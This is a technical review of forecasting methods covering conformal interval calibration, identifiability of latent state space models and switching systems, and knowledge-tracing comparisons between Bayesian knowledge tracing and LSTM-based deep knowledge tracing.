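Using too few calibration errors can be enough to make forecast intervals too narrow. *pyconformal* (2026) describes a forecasting package that uses two errors per horizon by default. A new error has a one-in-three chance of exceeding both, so such an interval can cover at most about 67% of outcomes. On three real series, the package's 90% intervals covered 61% to 66%. On a river series forecast with automatic exponential smoothing, coverage was 63.4% with the default and 79.5% with ten errors. It was 90.0% with split conformal prediction recalibrated at every step on all the errors so far.

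*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) compares methods on simulated series with a coverage target of 90%. When the process was stable, nearly all came very close to the target. After an abrupt shift, coverage fell to about 84% for split conformal prediction but stayed near 90% for adaptive conformal inference and EnbPI. Average coverage can hide periods of poor coverage. *conformalForecast* (2026) reports overall coverage near 90% on data from New South Wales, but coverage over the latest 100 intervals varied noticeably. Some of this variation is chance, since coverage measured over 100 independent intervals has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points when true coverage is 90%.

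Schweizer and colleagues made the most direct comparison for LSTMs. They forecast one step ahead on six collections of real series, with an LSTM and two other networks. To get a distribution, they used quantile regression, dropout with 100 passes, or ensembles of 15 networks, then calibrated each on a moving window of recent errors. Their main score, where lower is better, is the width of the interval plus 20 times the distance by which the actual value falls outside it, with an additional penalty if coverage falls clearly below 90%.

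They also built two artificial series to separate the sources of error, and turned off the moving window for both. In the first, the size of the noise varied over time. Before calibration, the LSTM's dropout intervals contained far too few of the observed values, as expected, because dropout measures disagreement among the network's predictions, not noise in the data. Calibration fixed the coverage of both dropout and quantile regression, but quantile regression gave tighter intervals, with a score of about 0.60 against 0.67 to 0.73 for intervals of constant width.

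In the second series, the test period contained cycles that were absent from the training and calibration data. Quantile regression failed to reach valid coverage with any form of calibration. Dropout did better when the calibration used the spread of its forecasts, because the copies' forecasts differed more in the unfamiliar period. This is one artificial series with 216 test points, so it illustrates a mechanism but doesn't establish a general ranking of the methods.

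The results on real data were similar. On an example series of solar power, which is never negative and often close to zero, the LSTM's score fell from 0.36 with constant-width intervals to 0.22 with calibrated quantile regression. On a weekly series from the M4 competition, dropout intervals that adapted to the spread still contained too few of the actual values after calibration. The pedestrian counts were among the hardest data for every method. Their test period included the COVID-19 pandemic, and neither the networks nor the moving calibration window could keep up with the change in foot traffic.

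## Whether fitted states and parameters have a definite meaning

A forecaster can check an interval for tomorrow's milk sales against the actual sales, but an interval for the underlying level of demand is harder to check because nobody records that level and a different model might define it differently. Rangapuram and colleagues present DeepState as a method that keeps the interpretability of state space models, and several other hybrids come with similar claims. To support such a claim, the data and the structure of the model must rule out other states that would fit equally well.

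Whether fitted states and parameters have a definite meaning is a question of identifiability. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023), a review, illustrates it with a simulated coin. A program draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. With μ = 1 and σ = 2, heads comes up 69% of the time, as it does with μ = 5 and σ = 10. Only the ratio μ/σ affects the tosses, so no number of tosses can determine μ. A fitted model could still give exactly the right probability of heads, but the review calls it futile to interpret the quantities in a model that isn't identifiable.

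### The same forecasts from different states

In a linear Gaussian model, the state affects the data only through the product $C z_t$. Suppose someone multiplies every state by an invertible matrix $M$, so that the new entries are mixtures of the old ones, and adjusts the model to match:

$$z'_t = M z_t, \qquad A' = M A M^{-1}, \qquad C' = C M^{-1}, \qquad Q' = M Q M^\top$$

Then $C' z'_t = C M^{-1} M z_t = C z_t$. With R unchanged and the starting state transformed in the same way, the new model gives every possible sales record the same probability as the old one. *Stochastic Gradient MCMC for State Space Models* (2018) uses these formulas to explain why the data alone can't determine $A$, $C$ and $Q$.

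If the milk shop uses a local linear trend model, the state holds a level and a slope:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now keep the level but replace the slope with the level plus the slope. This corresponds to an $M$ with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the formulas give

$$A' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

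Suppose demand is 12 crates and grows by 0.5 a day. The original model's state starts at (12, 0.5), then moves to (12.5, 0.5) and (13, 0.5). The new model's state starts at (12, 12.5), then moves to (12.5, 13) and (13, 13.5). Both models forecast sales of 12.5 and then 13 crates. But the second entry of the new state is the next day's expected level, and someone who mistook it for the slope would conclude that demand was growing by 12.5 crates a day.

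The gains and noise variances change too. If 4 unexpected crates raise the level by 2 and the slope by 0.4 in the original model, they raise the second entry of the new state by 2.4. If the level and slope have independent process noise with variances 1 and 0.25, the noise in the new entries has variances 1 and 1.25 and a covariance of 1. The forecasts and forecast intervals stay the same, so we can't use sales data to choose between the two versions.

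### What a fixed transition settles

Fixing both $A$ and $C$ at their original values removes this ambiguity. An invertible $M$ leaves $A$ unchanged only if $M$ has rows (a, b) and (0, a). It then leaves $C$ unchanged only if a = 1 and b = 0, which makes $M$ the identity matrix. DeepState relied on a fixed structure of this kind to recover known weekday means from synthetic data.

Fixing $C$ alone doesn't remove the ambiguity here, because both versions have the same $C$. *Stochastic Gradient MCMC for State Space Models* addresses the ambiguity by setting the first rows and columns of $C$ to the identity matrix, but this works only if there are at least as many observed series as state entries.

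Even with the coordinates settled, some parameters may remain undetermined. *The Continuous Latent Ornstein–Uhlenbeck Dynamics Framework* (2026), which models repeated categorical measurements, makes this point about its own "anchors", measurements that each depend on only one latent quantity. The same happens in the milk shop if the noise in the level and the noise in the slope can be correlated. Let $d_t = y_t - 2y_{t-1} + y_{t-2}$ be the change in the daily change in sales. Write $q_l$ and $q_s$ for the process noise variances of the level and slope, and $c$ for their covariance. Then

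$$\mathrm{Var}(d_t) = q_s + 2q_l - 2c + 6R, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(d_t, d_{t-1}) = c - q_l - 4R, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(d_t, d_{t-2}) = R$$

All longer-range covariances are zero. If the modeller sets $c$ to zero, a long enough record gives three equations for three variances. If $c$ is free, the same three equations have four unknowns. A level variance of 1 with no covariance then fits exactly as well as a level variance of 1.3 with a covariance of 0.3, given suitable starting values. Interpreting the level's variance therefore requires the usual assumption of independent noise.

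Learning $A$ and $C$ freely brings back the whole ambiguity. $M$ has four free numbers when the state has two entries, and 64 in the eight-entry version of DeepState in which Jung and colleagues let the network supply both rules. *Network estimation in State Space Model with L1-regularization constraint* (2013) points out that an unconstrained model has infinitely many solutions with the same likelihood, so two training runs can end with different states and equally good forecasts.

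The usual version of DeepState, with both rules fixed, has a smaller ambiguity. Its network supplies both the daily offset and the starting level, and adding 3 crates to every offset while subtracting 3 from the starting level leaves every forecast unchanged. Changes in the level over time still have a definite size, but a level of 10 can be read as total demand only if a rule sets the offset, such as by making it zero on ordinary days.

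### Nonlinear decoders and normal noise

A neural network decoder also allows nonlinear changes of coordinates. For example, a model could store the cube of demand and have the decoder take the cube root, so a rise of 1 in the state wouldn't correspond to a fixed number of crates. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that models this general aren't identifiable without further structure. *Meta-iLaD* (2026) notes that the well-known deep latent models, including the Deep Markov Model and the Kalman variational autoencoder, were built for prediction and don't establish identifiability.

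Normal process noise excludes most nonlinear changes of coordinates. If tomorrow's demand is normally distributed given today's, its cube has a skewed distribution, which a model with normal transitions can't produce. In *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, Tolle and Balsells-Rodas (2026) prove that if the decoder is injective (no two states give the same expected observation), normal transitions leave only affine changes of coordinates, $z' = Mz + b$.

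Injectivity, which requires different states to give different expected observations, is a strong condition for ordinary forecasting. The shop's level-and-slope model doesn't meet it, because expected sales in a given period depend only on that period's level. A single image of a pendulum doesn't show its velocity either. Proofs that require an injective decoder therefore suit video or recordings from many electrodes better than a single sales series, where a fixed transition has to give the states their meaning.

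Normal noise doesn't help to separate the entries of the state. Suppose the shop's demand comes from residents and commuters, and each part changes from day to day by independent normal noise with variance 1. The noises in their sum and difference are then also normal and independent, so a model could just as well use the sum and difference as its state. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent Representation for Multivariate Time Series with Structural Dynamics* (2026) proves that this problem remains even if the noise's mean and covariance matrix vary with covariates. Under its assumptions, non-normal noise leaves only the order, scale and shift of the entries ambiguous.

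Varying the noise does help if the model also requires each entry's noise to be independent of the others' under all conditions. Suppose the commuters' variance rises from 1 to 4 during school holidays while the residents' stays at 1. The covariance between the noise in the sum and the noise in the difference is the commuters' variance minus the residents', so it rises from 0 to 3, and the model can no longer use the sum and difference as its entries. Doubling both variances would have kept the covariance at 0, so the ratio of holiday to term-time variance must differ between the entries.

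*Identifying latent state transition in non-linear dynamical systems* (Hızlı, Yıldız and colleagues, 2024) uses changing noise to identify a nonlinear transition. The noise must either depend on an observed condition, such as the weather around a drone, or be correlated over time. The decoder must also be injective, each state entry must have its own noise source, and the noise distribution must vary in enough different ways. The data then determine the state entries up to their order and a separate distortion of each one. This separates resident demand from commuter demand, but the model might still store the cube of commuter demand.

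Interventions can also help identify the parts of the state. If the shop could disturb commuter demand alone, for example by closing the commuter car park for a day, the response would help show which part of the state represents commuter demand. Tolle and Balsells-Rodas prove that suitable interventions leave only the order, scale and shift of the state's components undetermined, even when the transitions are nonlinear. They applied their model to brain recordings from macaques and humans, with electrical stimulation as the intervention, and predicted responses to stimulation that was not in the training data.

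### Models that switch between regimes

Without interventions or labelled conditions, researchers can try to infer the conditions with a model. In a switching model, a hidden discrete variable called the regime determines which transition applies at each step, for instance one for term time and another for school holidays. Three papers led by Carles Balsells-Rodas of Imperial College London prove what can be learned about such models from data.

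The earliest, *On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems* (Balsells-Rodas, Wang and Li, 2023), assumes that each regime has its own nonlinear transition with normal noise. The functions for its mean and variance must be analytic, a strong form of smoothness. Two analytic functions that agree on even a small region agree everywhere, so no two regimes can behave identically in part of the state space and differently elsewhere. If the observations are themselves the states, the data determine the number of regimes and their transitions up to relabelling, meaning that the numbering of the regimes is arbitrary.

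Hidden states are determined only up to an affine map, and only under the further conditions that the decoder is piecewise linear and almost every possible observation comes from a single state. The proof also assumes that the distribution of the observation noise is known, whereas in the milk shop R has to be estimated. The individual network weights are never identifiable, because different weights can compute the same function.

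Balsells-Rodas, Matsui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies*, let the transition depend on several previous states. This can make the injectivity condition easier to meet, since a pendulum's velocity, for example, can be computed from its last two positions and doesn't need its own entry in the state. They also show that the hidden states are determined up to order, scale and shift, rather than only up to an affine map. This requires independent noise in each entry and, for at least one pair of regimes, a variance ratio that is different for every entry, as in the example of residents and commuters. The shop's model would then separate the two kinds of demand, but it wouldn't show which was which or measure either one in crates.

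In both papers, the proofs for hidden states require a piecewise linear decoder. *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) allows any smooth invertible decoder and lets the chance of a switch depend on the current state, as when a bouncing ball changes direction at a wall. The data again determine the regimes up to relabelling and the states up to an affine map. If the variance ratios differ enough, only the order, scale and offset of the state's components remain undetermined.

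In exchange, the dynamics must meet more conditions. In some part of the state space, regimes must tend to persist, and some histories must make it clear which regime is active. Each regime needs at least one state entry in which no other regime is noisier, and ties require a further condition. At least one regime must have a transition that carries every small change in the state forward. Requiring an invertible decoder also excludes videos in which one object hides another.

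### Checking the conditions on real data

A modeller can build many of these conditions into the network, for example by choosing smooth activation functions and independent noise. This ensures that the fitted model is in the class the theorems cover, but the real process may not be. Under the theorems, any two models in the class that give the same data distribution are identical except for the stated changes. If real demand has no distinct regimes, for example, the best-fitting switching model will still divide it into regimes.

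The recurrent-switching paper calls checking assumptions on real data a "fundamental limitation" of identifiability theory. Partial checks are possible, such as training the model several times to see whether the states agree after reordering and rescaling, or looking at whether the fitted variance ratios differ. Disagreement between runs would be a warning, but the runs could also agree because they all made the same mistake.

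The 2023 paper illustrates how hard it is to judge results on real data. It fits two-regime models to monthly records of El Niño and Indian rainfall from 1871 to 2016. Without information about the season, the models assigned one regime to May to September and the other to October to April. The linear version found an effect of El Niño on rainfall only in summer, in line with earlier climate research. The nonlinear version found additional links that have no scientific support so far. The paper suggests that correlations may appear as causal effects in a flexible model, perhaps because something else influences both series. The theorem covers the nonlinear version too, so identifiability did not prevent these unsupported links.

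In the multi-lag paper, the main real-data test of the variance condition used daily prices of 100 American stocks from ten sectors. The model had 11 state entries, intended to represent the ten sectors and the whole market. When trained on daily returns, it found regimes of low, medium and high volatility, but its state entries showed little connection to the sectors. When trained on log prices, several entries corresponded to one or two sectors. The authors expected this difference because turning prices into returns tends to even out the noise ratios on which the theorem depends. The result fits their explanation, but prices also contain long trends that returns don't, and these might make sectors easier to separate in any model. The fitted states also can't be checked directly, because there is no true set of sector states to compare them with.

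Even when the conditions hold, training may not find the right state. On synthetic data that met the variance condition, the multi-lag model recovered the states almost perfectly up to an affine map, but matched individual entries less well when there were more lags and state entries. Training maximizes the evidence lower bound, which the authors say doesn't guarantee recovering the true parameters even with unlimited data. Klushyn and colleagues had found that this bound can be high even when the state omits velocity. Some violations of the conditions may be harmless. The model still estimated the regimes' transitions fairly well when the authors made them coincide over part of the state space, which violates one of the assumptions.

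The recurrent-switching model avoids the bound and maximises the exact likelihood. On videos of a ball bouncing in a box, its regime labels scored 1.000 for observed frames and 0.932 for forecast frames, where 1 is perfect. An earlier switching model with no identifiability guarantee scored nearly as well, at 0.998 and 0.913. For forecasts 500 frames ahead, the image error was 0.027, against 0.028 for a variational recurrent network, whose state also has no such guarantee. Identifiability therefore did not reduce accuracy in this test, but accurate long forecasts were possible without it.

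### A linear decoder with shrinkage

In *Interpretable Latent Variables in Deep State Space Models*, Wu, Matteson and Wells (2022) simplify the decoder instead of proving identifiability. They consider DeepState perhaps the most interpretable of the earlier hybrids, but object that its coefficients can change freely over time, which obscures how the state relates to the observations.

The change-of-coordinates argument supports this objection when the network supplies both rules. $M$ can then differ from day to day, so the same state entry could be the slope on Monday and the level plus the slope on Tuesday. The objection is weaker against the usual DeepState, where only the noise variances and the offset change from day to day.

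In the model of Wu and colleagues, the matrix $C$ that turns the state into an expected observation is learned but stays the same at every step. With $x_t$ for the covariates, the main equations are

$$h_t = \text{GRU}(h_{t-1}, y_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad z^*_t \sim N\big(\mu(h_t, z_{t-1}),\, \sigma^2(h_t, z_{t-1})\big)$$

$$z_{t,i} = s_{t,i}\, z^*_{t,i}, \qquad y_t \sim N\big(C z_t,\, \sigma_y^2(z_t)\big)$$

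Neural networks compute μ, σ and $\sigma_y$, and training maximises an evidence lower bound. The factor $s_{t,i}$ shrinks entry $i$ of the state towards zero:

$$s_{t,i} = \frac{c\,\tau \lambda_{t,i}}{\sqrt{c^2 + \tau^2 \lambda_{t,i}^2}}$$

Here τ sets the overall amount of shrinkage, $\lambda_{t,i}$ lets a single entry avoid it at a particular step, and $c$ (unrelated to the covariance above) is an upper limit. With τ = 0.1 and $c$ = 2, an entry with λ = 1 has a factor of 0.10, while an entry with λ = 100 has a factor of 1.96. Under the prior distribution of λ, most values are near or below 1 but a few can be very large, so few entries should be active at once.

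Wu and colleagues interpret the entries as random effects in a linear mixed model. Each entry multiplied by its coefficient in $C$ gives a varying contribution, and these contributions add up to the expected observation. The decoder receives only the state, but the GRU reads past observations and influences the next state, so the state doesn't carry all the information about the past. The choice of coordinates also remains open in principle, because applying $M$ to the state can be offset by a change in $C$. The shrinkage favours coordinates in which most entries are close to zero, but this doesn't guarantee that only one choice fits.

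### Accuracy and ablations

Wu and colleagues tested the model on the electricity data used for DeepState and on traffic data from 440 motorway lanes, using six days of history to forecast the next 48 hours. The table gives the total absolute error divided by the total of the observations, followed by the root mean squared error divided by the mean observation. The ± values are error bars over four training runs.

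| Model | Electricity, absolute error | Electricity, RMSE | Traffic, absolute error | Traffic, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.342 ± 0.001 | 0.892 ± 0.002 | 0.372 ± 0.001 | 1.324 ± 0.004 |
| DeepAR | 0.079 ± 0.003 | 0.661 ± 0.012 | 0.178 ± 0.007 | 0.433 ± 0.009 |
| DeepState | 0.082 ± 0.008 | 0.674 ± 0.023 | 0.185 ± 0.018 | 0.456 ± 0.015 |
| Wu and colleagues' model | 0.071 ± 0.005 | 0.502 ± 0.035 | 0.125 ± 0.013 | 0.373 ± 0.021 |

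The absolute error was 10% lower than DeepAR's for electricity and 30% lower for traffic. Each dataset had only one test week, and Vuong's results showed how much scores on the electricity data can vary between weeks, so the lead of 0.008 on electricity is weak evidence. The traffic result is more convincing. Wu and colleagues conclude that the interpretable state does not reduce accuracy, and they credit the shrinkage for the improvement over DeepState. However, the two models also differ in other ways, including that DeepState's network doesn't receive past observations.

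The ablations test whether the shrinkage factors identify the unimportant entries. When Wu and colleagues ignored randomly chosen factors at test time, the error rose considerably, especially when they ignored more than 25% of them. When they set the half of the entries with the lowest shrinkage values to zero, the error rose only a little. This suggests that the factors indicate which entries matter. But the two tests differ both in how they choose the entries and in what they do to them, so setting randomly chosen entries to zero would have been a cleaner control.

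Another ablation compared the linear decoder with a neural one by setting the smallest state entries to zero. With the linear decoder, removing the smaller half raised the error by only 4.9%. (The paper's text has "decreases", but the context makes clear it means an increase.) The pattern was less clear with the neural decoder. In a linear decoder, a small entry contributes little unless its coefficient is large, so this result follows partly from the design. It is still useful, because someone examining the 30 state entries of the electricity model could ignore about half of them. The whole model has 296,808 parameters, and the ablations don't make the networks that drive the state any easier to interpret.

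### Recovering a known state

*Deep Bayesian Filtering for Nonlinear Structural System Identification* separates three tests that researchers often confuse: reconstructing the observations, forecasting them, and recovering the true state. Only recovery can show that a state is physically interpretable and not just a useful set of numbers. The electricity and traffic data don't allow this test, so Wu and colleagues also simulated a linear system with a two-entry state and one observed series:

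$$y_t = z_{t,1} + 0.5\, z_{t,2} + \varepsilon_t$$

The observation noise had variance 1, and both state entries also responded to a known random input. The model trained on 2,560 sequences of 100 steps and forecast another 128. Its 90% intervals covered 88.4% of the observations but only 70.3% of the true state values. The intervals therefore missed the state about three times as often as they should have, though Wu and colleagues present the result as evidence that the model can recover the true state. If the errors were normal and centred on zero, the model's standard deviations for the state would be roughly two thirds of the right size.

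The observations could not have revealed this problem because they depend only on a weighted sum of the two entries, so errors in one can cancel errors in the other. Observation noise also makes up much of the forecast variance. The comparison with the true state requires both states to be in the same coordinates. A freely learned $C$ doesn't ensure this, and the paper doesn't explain how the two were matched. Some of the missing coverage may therefore come from mismatched coordinates and not from intervals that are too narrow.

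## Predicting students' answers: an LSTM against a four-parameter latent-state model

A tutoring program records whether a student's answers are right or wrong, but not whether the student has learned the skill behind them. Knowledge tracing infers this from past answers and predicts the next one, so that the program can choose exercises and decide when the student should move on. From the mid-1990s, the standard tool was a latent-state model with four parameters per skill. In 2015 an LSTM appeared to beat it by a wide margin, and several groups then looked for the reasons.

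### Mastered or not mastered

Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), which Corbett and Anderson introduced in 1994, assumes that a student either has mastered a skill or has not. It is a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state takes one of a few values and switches between them with fixed probabilities. Like the Kalman filter, BKT alternates between predicting and updating, and both steps are exact. Since the state has only two values, the probability of mastery, $m$, describes its whole distribution.

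The four parameters are also probabilities. Prior mastery is the value of $m$ before the first exercise. The learning rate $T$ is the chance that a student who lacks the skill acquires it during an exercise. The guess rate $g$ is the chance of a right answer without mastery, and the slip rate $s$ is the chance of a wrong answer despite it. The prediction for the next answer is

$$P(\text{right}) = m(1-s) + (1-m)g$$

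Bayes' rule then turns $m$ into an updated value $m'$, and the transition adds the chance of learning:

$$m' = \frac{m(1-s)}{P(\text{right})} \;\text{ after a right answer}, \qquad m' = \frac{ms}{1 - P(\text{right})} \;\text{ after a wrong one}$$

$$m_{\text{next}} = m' + (1-m')\,T$$

Saputra (2026), in *When Knowledge-Tracing Rankings Depend on Available History*, runs BKT with a prior mastery of 0.20, a learning rate of 0.15, a guess rate of 0.20 and a slip rate of 0.10. The chance of a right first answer is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34. A right first answer raises the probability of mastery from 0.20 to 0.18 / 0.34 = 0.53, and the learning step raises it to 0.60. A wrong first answer instead lowers the probability from 0.20 to 0.03, and the learning step raises it to 0.18.

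In BKT, unlike in the local level model, the stated variance depends on the observed value. The variance of a two-valued state is $m(1-m)$. Here it starts at 0.16, rises to 0.25 after a right answer (before the learning step) and falls to 0.03 after a wrong one. The right answer leaves more uncertainty because it may have been a guess.

The data may not determine the values of all four named parameters. *StanBKT* (Pradhan, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes identifiability as a well-known problem for BKT and suggests prior distributions as a partial remedy. For example, changing prior mastery to 0 and the guess rate to 0.34, with learning and slip unchanged, leaves the expected share of right answers at every attempt exactly the same. The two settings differ only in the patterns within individual students' answers. After a right first answer, the chance of a right second answer is 0.62 under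 the original values and 0.42 under the new ones. Someone who fitted only the average learning curve couldn't tell whether a third of the class had guessed or some of them already knew the material.

### One LSTM for every skill

BKT fits a separate model to each skill. *Deep Knowledge Tracing* (Piech, Bassen and colleagues, 2015) replaced these models with one LSTM, usually called DKT. At each step, its input marks which exercise the student answered and whether the answer was right. Its output lists the probability of a correct answer for each exercise or skill the program might set next. Training compares the probability for the exercise that was set with the student's answer. With 50 skills and 200 hidden entries, the LSTM cell has 240,800 weights and the final layer has 10,050, about 250,000 in total. BKT needs 200 parameters for the same skills.

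The usual score is the AUC, the area under a curve of true against false positive rates. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On Assistments, a public record of school mathematics practice, Piech and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.86 for DKT and 0.67 for standard BKT. The best earlier result was 0.69, and they described the improvement over it as a 25% gain. On data from Khan Academy, a free learning site, DKT scored 0.85 and BKT 0.68.

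### What BKT left out

In *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*, Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016) proposed four patterns in the data that an LSTM could exploit and BKT could not.

Recent answers may predict the next one better than old answers do, for instance because a distracted student stays distracted for several exercises. On Assistments, an exponentially weighted average of past answers with a half-life of about five steps predicted the next answer better than classic BKT did. This average is exponential smoothing with one parameter, a gain of roughly 0.13.

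The order of exercises across skills may also matter, since psychologists have found that students learn more when exercises for two skills alternate than when they come in two blocks. BKT can't use this order because it splits the record by skill before fitting. For the same reason, it can't use similarity between skills, such as when practice in one improves another. It also can't use a student's general ability, although in Assistments, accuracy on the skills studied so far had a correlation of 0.39 with accuracy on the next skill.

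Khajah and colleagues then added three extensions to BKT that researchers had already proposed. One is forgetting, a probability $F$ of moving from mastery back to non-mastery. Classic BKT sets $F$ to zero, so its estimate becomes very hard to shift. With the parameters above, after ten right answers it takes nine wrong ones to bring the probability of mastery below one half, compared with two when $F$ = 0.05. Forgetting has much the same effect as process noise in the local level model, where the gain would shrink towards zero if Q were zero. It also captures some of the order in which students practise different skills, because each exercise on another skill counts as a further chance to forget.

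Skill discovery accounts for similarity between exercises by regrouping them into skills. The search starts from the experts' labels and favors groupings in which accuracy rises with practice as BKT predicts. The ability extension adds a latent ability for each student, and higher ability raises the guess rate and lowers the slip rate. A new student's estimated ability starts from the distribution in the training data and becomes more precise with each answer.

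### Closing most of the gap

Khajah and colleagues couldn't get permission to use the Khan Academy data. They used Assistments, Piech and colleagues' simulated students, and two other datasets, one from 333 college students in an engineering course on statics and one from 182 middle-school students learning Spanish.

| Data | Classic BKT | BKT with all three extensions | DKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistments | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
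| Simulated students | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Statics | slightly below 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Spanish | close to 0.846 | 0.846 | 0.836 |

The most helpful extension varied by dataset. On Assistments, adding forgetting alone brought the score to 0.83. Adding ability and skill discovery as well didn't improve it further, which puzzled Khajah and colleagues, since ability helps with predictions across skills and forgetting helps within one. Skill discovery helped most with the simulated students, where the models received no skill labels. On statics, ability helped most, though not by much.

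When they ran classic BKT themselves on Assistments, it scored 0.73 instead of 0.67. They attribute this difference, 31.6% of the original 0.19 gap, to the way Piech and colleagues seem to have calculated BKT's AUC. Adding forgetting to BKT closed another 50.6% of the gap (52.6% using the rounded scores), leaving the LSTM 0.03 ahead.

An AUC can be calculated by pooling all the answers or by averaging the AUCs of separate skills, and the two methods can give different results. For example, if students get 90% of answers right on an easy skill and 40% on a hard one, with equal numbers of exercises, a model that predicts 0.9 for every easy exercise and 0.4 for every hard one has an AUC of 0.5 within each skill but a pooled AUC of 0.77. Piech and colleagues' published code pools the answers for DKT. Khajah and colleagues got close to the reported 0.67 for BKT by averaging over skills, or by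 treating all exercises as one skill, but they couldn't establish which method, if either, had produced the reported figure.

Khajah and colleagues conclude that extended BKT performs as well as DKT on average. The simulated students contribute a lot to that average, and on the three real data sets DKT is ahead by about 0.01. Each real data set had a single split into training and test students, so differences of 0.01 are probably too small to interpret. When skill discovery could regroup individual exercises on Assistments, BKT reached 0.90. Comparing this with DKT's 0.86 isn't fair, because DKT didn't have the same labels, and Khajah and colleagues expected them to improve DKT too.

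As in radar tracking, much of the network's apparent advantage came from comparing it with an underdeveloped baseline. Khajah and colleagues acknowledge that extending the baseline required domain expertise and a separate solution for each limitation, while DKT is a generic network with nothing in it specific to learning or forgetting. Fitting the model with skill discovery also requires slow random sampling. But the fitted model gives a forgetting rate, an ability for each student and an explicit list of which exercises belong together.

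### Duplicated records

In 2016 Xiong and colleagues found duplicated records in the Assistments file. If the same answer appears twice in a row, a model can predict the second copy from the first. An LSTM can learn to repeat the last answer, whereas classic BKT treats the copy as more evidence about mastery. Khajah and colleagues had used the same data split as Piech and colleagues, so their scores may also be too high, including those of BKT with forgetting, which follows recent answers more closely. *When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?* (Gervet, Koedinger and colleagues, 2020) cites Xiong and colleagues for the finding that DKT's gain was smaller than first reported.

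The size of the LSTM's lead depends on how one prepares the data. *On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing* (Ding and Larson, 2021) reports AUCs for three versions of the 2009–10 file. DKT scored 0.81, 0.82 and 0.75, and BKT scored 0.60, 0.63 and 0.63. Performance factors analysis (PFA), a logistic regression on counts of a student's past right and wrong answers, scored 0.70, 0.73 and 0.73. The LSTM's lead over PFA ranged from 0.02 to 0.11.

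The problem partly remains. Saputra compared a widely used copy of the 2009–10 data with the official corrected release and found that, for 817 of the 4,148 students in both, the answer sequences differed between the two versions.

### Rankings in 2026

Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, tested two classical models, DKT and three attention-based networks (SAKT, AKT and SAINT) on four public data sets with up to 200,000 answers each. EdNet comes from Korean test preparation, DBE-KT22 from a university database course in Australia, and Junyi from school mathematics in Taiwan. The last column is relevant to a separate question about decisions. It gives the share of student–skill records on Assistments that reach a mastery threshold of 0.80.

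| Model | AUC, Assistments | AUC, EdNet | AUC, DBE-KT22 | AUC, Junyi | Reach 0.80 on Assistments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BKT | 0.567 | 0.571 | 0.514 | 0.508 | 88.9% |
| PFA | 0.709 | 0.623 | 0.711 | 0.672 | 33.2% |
| DKT | 0.750 | 0.628 | 0.772 | 0.701 | 11.3% |
| SAKT | 0.734 | 0.622 | 0.770 | 0.686 | 11.4% |
| AKT | 0.730 | 0.597 | 0.766 | 0.684 | 12.7% |
| SAINT | 0.713 | 0.596 | 0.765 | 0.691 | 6.9% |

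The LSTM has the highest AUC on all four data sets. BKT's AUC is so low that the implementation may be partly responsible, since others have reported 0.60 to 0.73 for BKT on versions of Assistments. The BKT model used here is also the classic version, without the extensions. AUC measures only ranking, but on log-loss, which also penalises probabilities that are too high or too low, BKT beat PFA on three of the four data sets.

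With more data, attention models can outperform DKT. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Evaluation Framework for Benchmark and Model Diagnosis in Knowledge Tracing*, scored neural models on over a million answers from a 2020 competition. AKT reached an AUC of 0.800 and DKT 0.766. On Assistments data from 2015, the two were nearly equal, at 0.726 and 0.727. The best model on the competition data was simpleKT, at 0.801. *Ensuring Reliability in Programming Knowledge Tracing* (2026) cites simpleKT as evidence that a simpler network can match more complex ones. Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026), in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, report similarly small differences between networks on a commercial mathematics platform. DKT predicted 71.8% of answers correctly and SAKT 72.7%, compared with 66.5% for a baseline that uses only each question's average success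 rate.

None of these comparisons gives the simple models the same information as the networks. PFA receives counts for one skill, while an LSTM receives every answer in order. Saputra therefore restricted all models to the same 20 previous answers. He tested them on 20,592 answers from 582 students in the 2015 Assistments data, using the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predicted probability, so lower is better. A logistic regression scored 0.1767 using counts within the window, both for the current skill and for all skills together. A gated recurrent unit scored 0.1751. Saputra then gave the regression three facts about order: the result of the last answer, the last result on the current skill, and how long ago that last result was. With these added, the regression scored 0.1739, slightly better than the network.

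The 95% interval for the difference between the last two is 0.0001 to 0.0024, so the regression's lead is small and barely distinguishable from zero. The network had only modest training, from one random starting point. It also did worse than the regression when both received only one previous answer, where order can't matter, and it gained more than the regression when both received 20. Its deficit therefore probably doesn't come from failing to use the history. In an earlier sample, with the full history and no order features for the regression, the network won by 0.0047. Like extended BKT, Saputra's regression caught up after someone worked out which features of the history mattered.

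### What the LSTM's state contains

To see what DKT tracks, Ding and Larson fed it 100 correct answers in a row on a single skill, repeating the test for three skills. The network's internal activations differed at first but became nearly identical. After 20 correct answers, its predictions for most skills were above 0.5, whichever skill had been practised. They conclude that DKT mainly learns a student's general ability and does not track each skill separately. Such long streaks on one skill may be unusual in real data, so the test could exaggerate the effect, but ability was also one of the four regularities that Khajah and colleagues had proposed.

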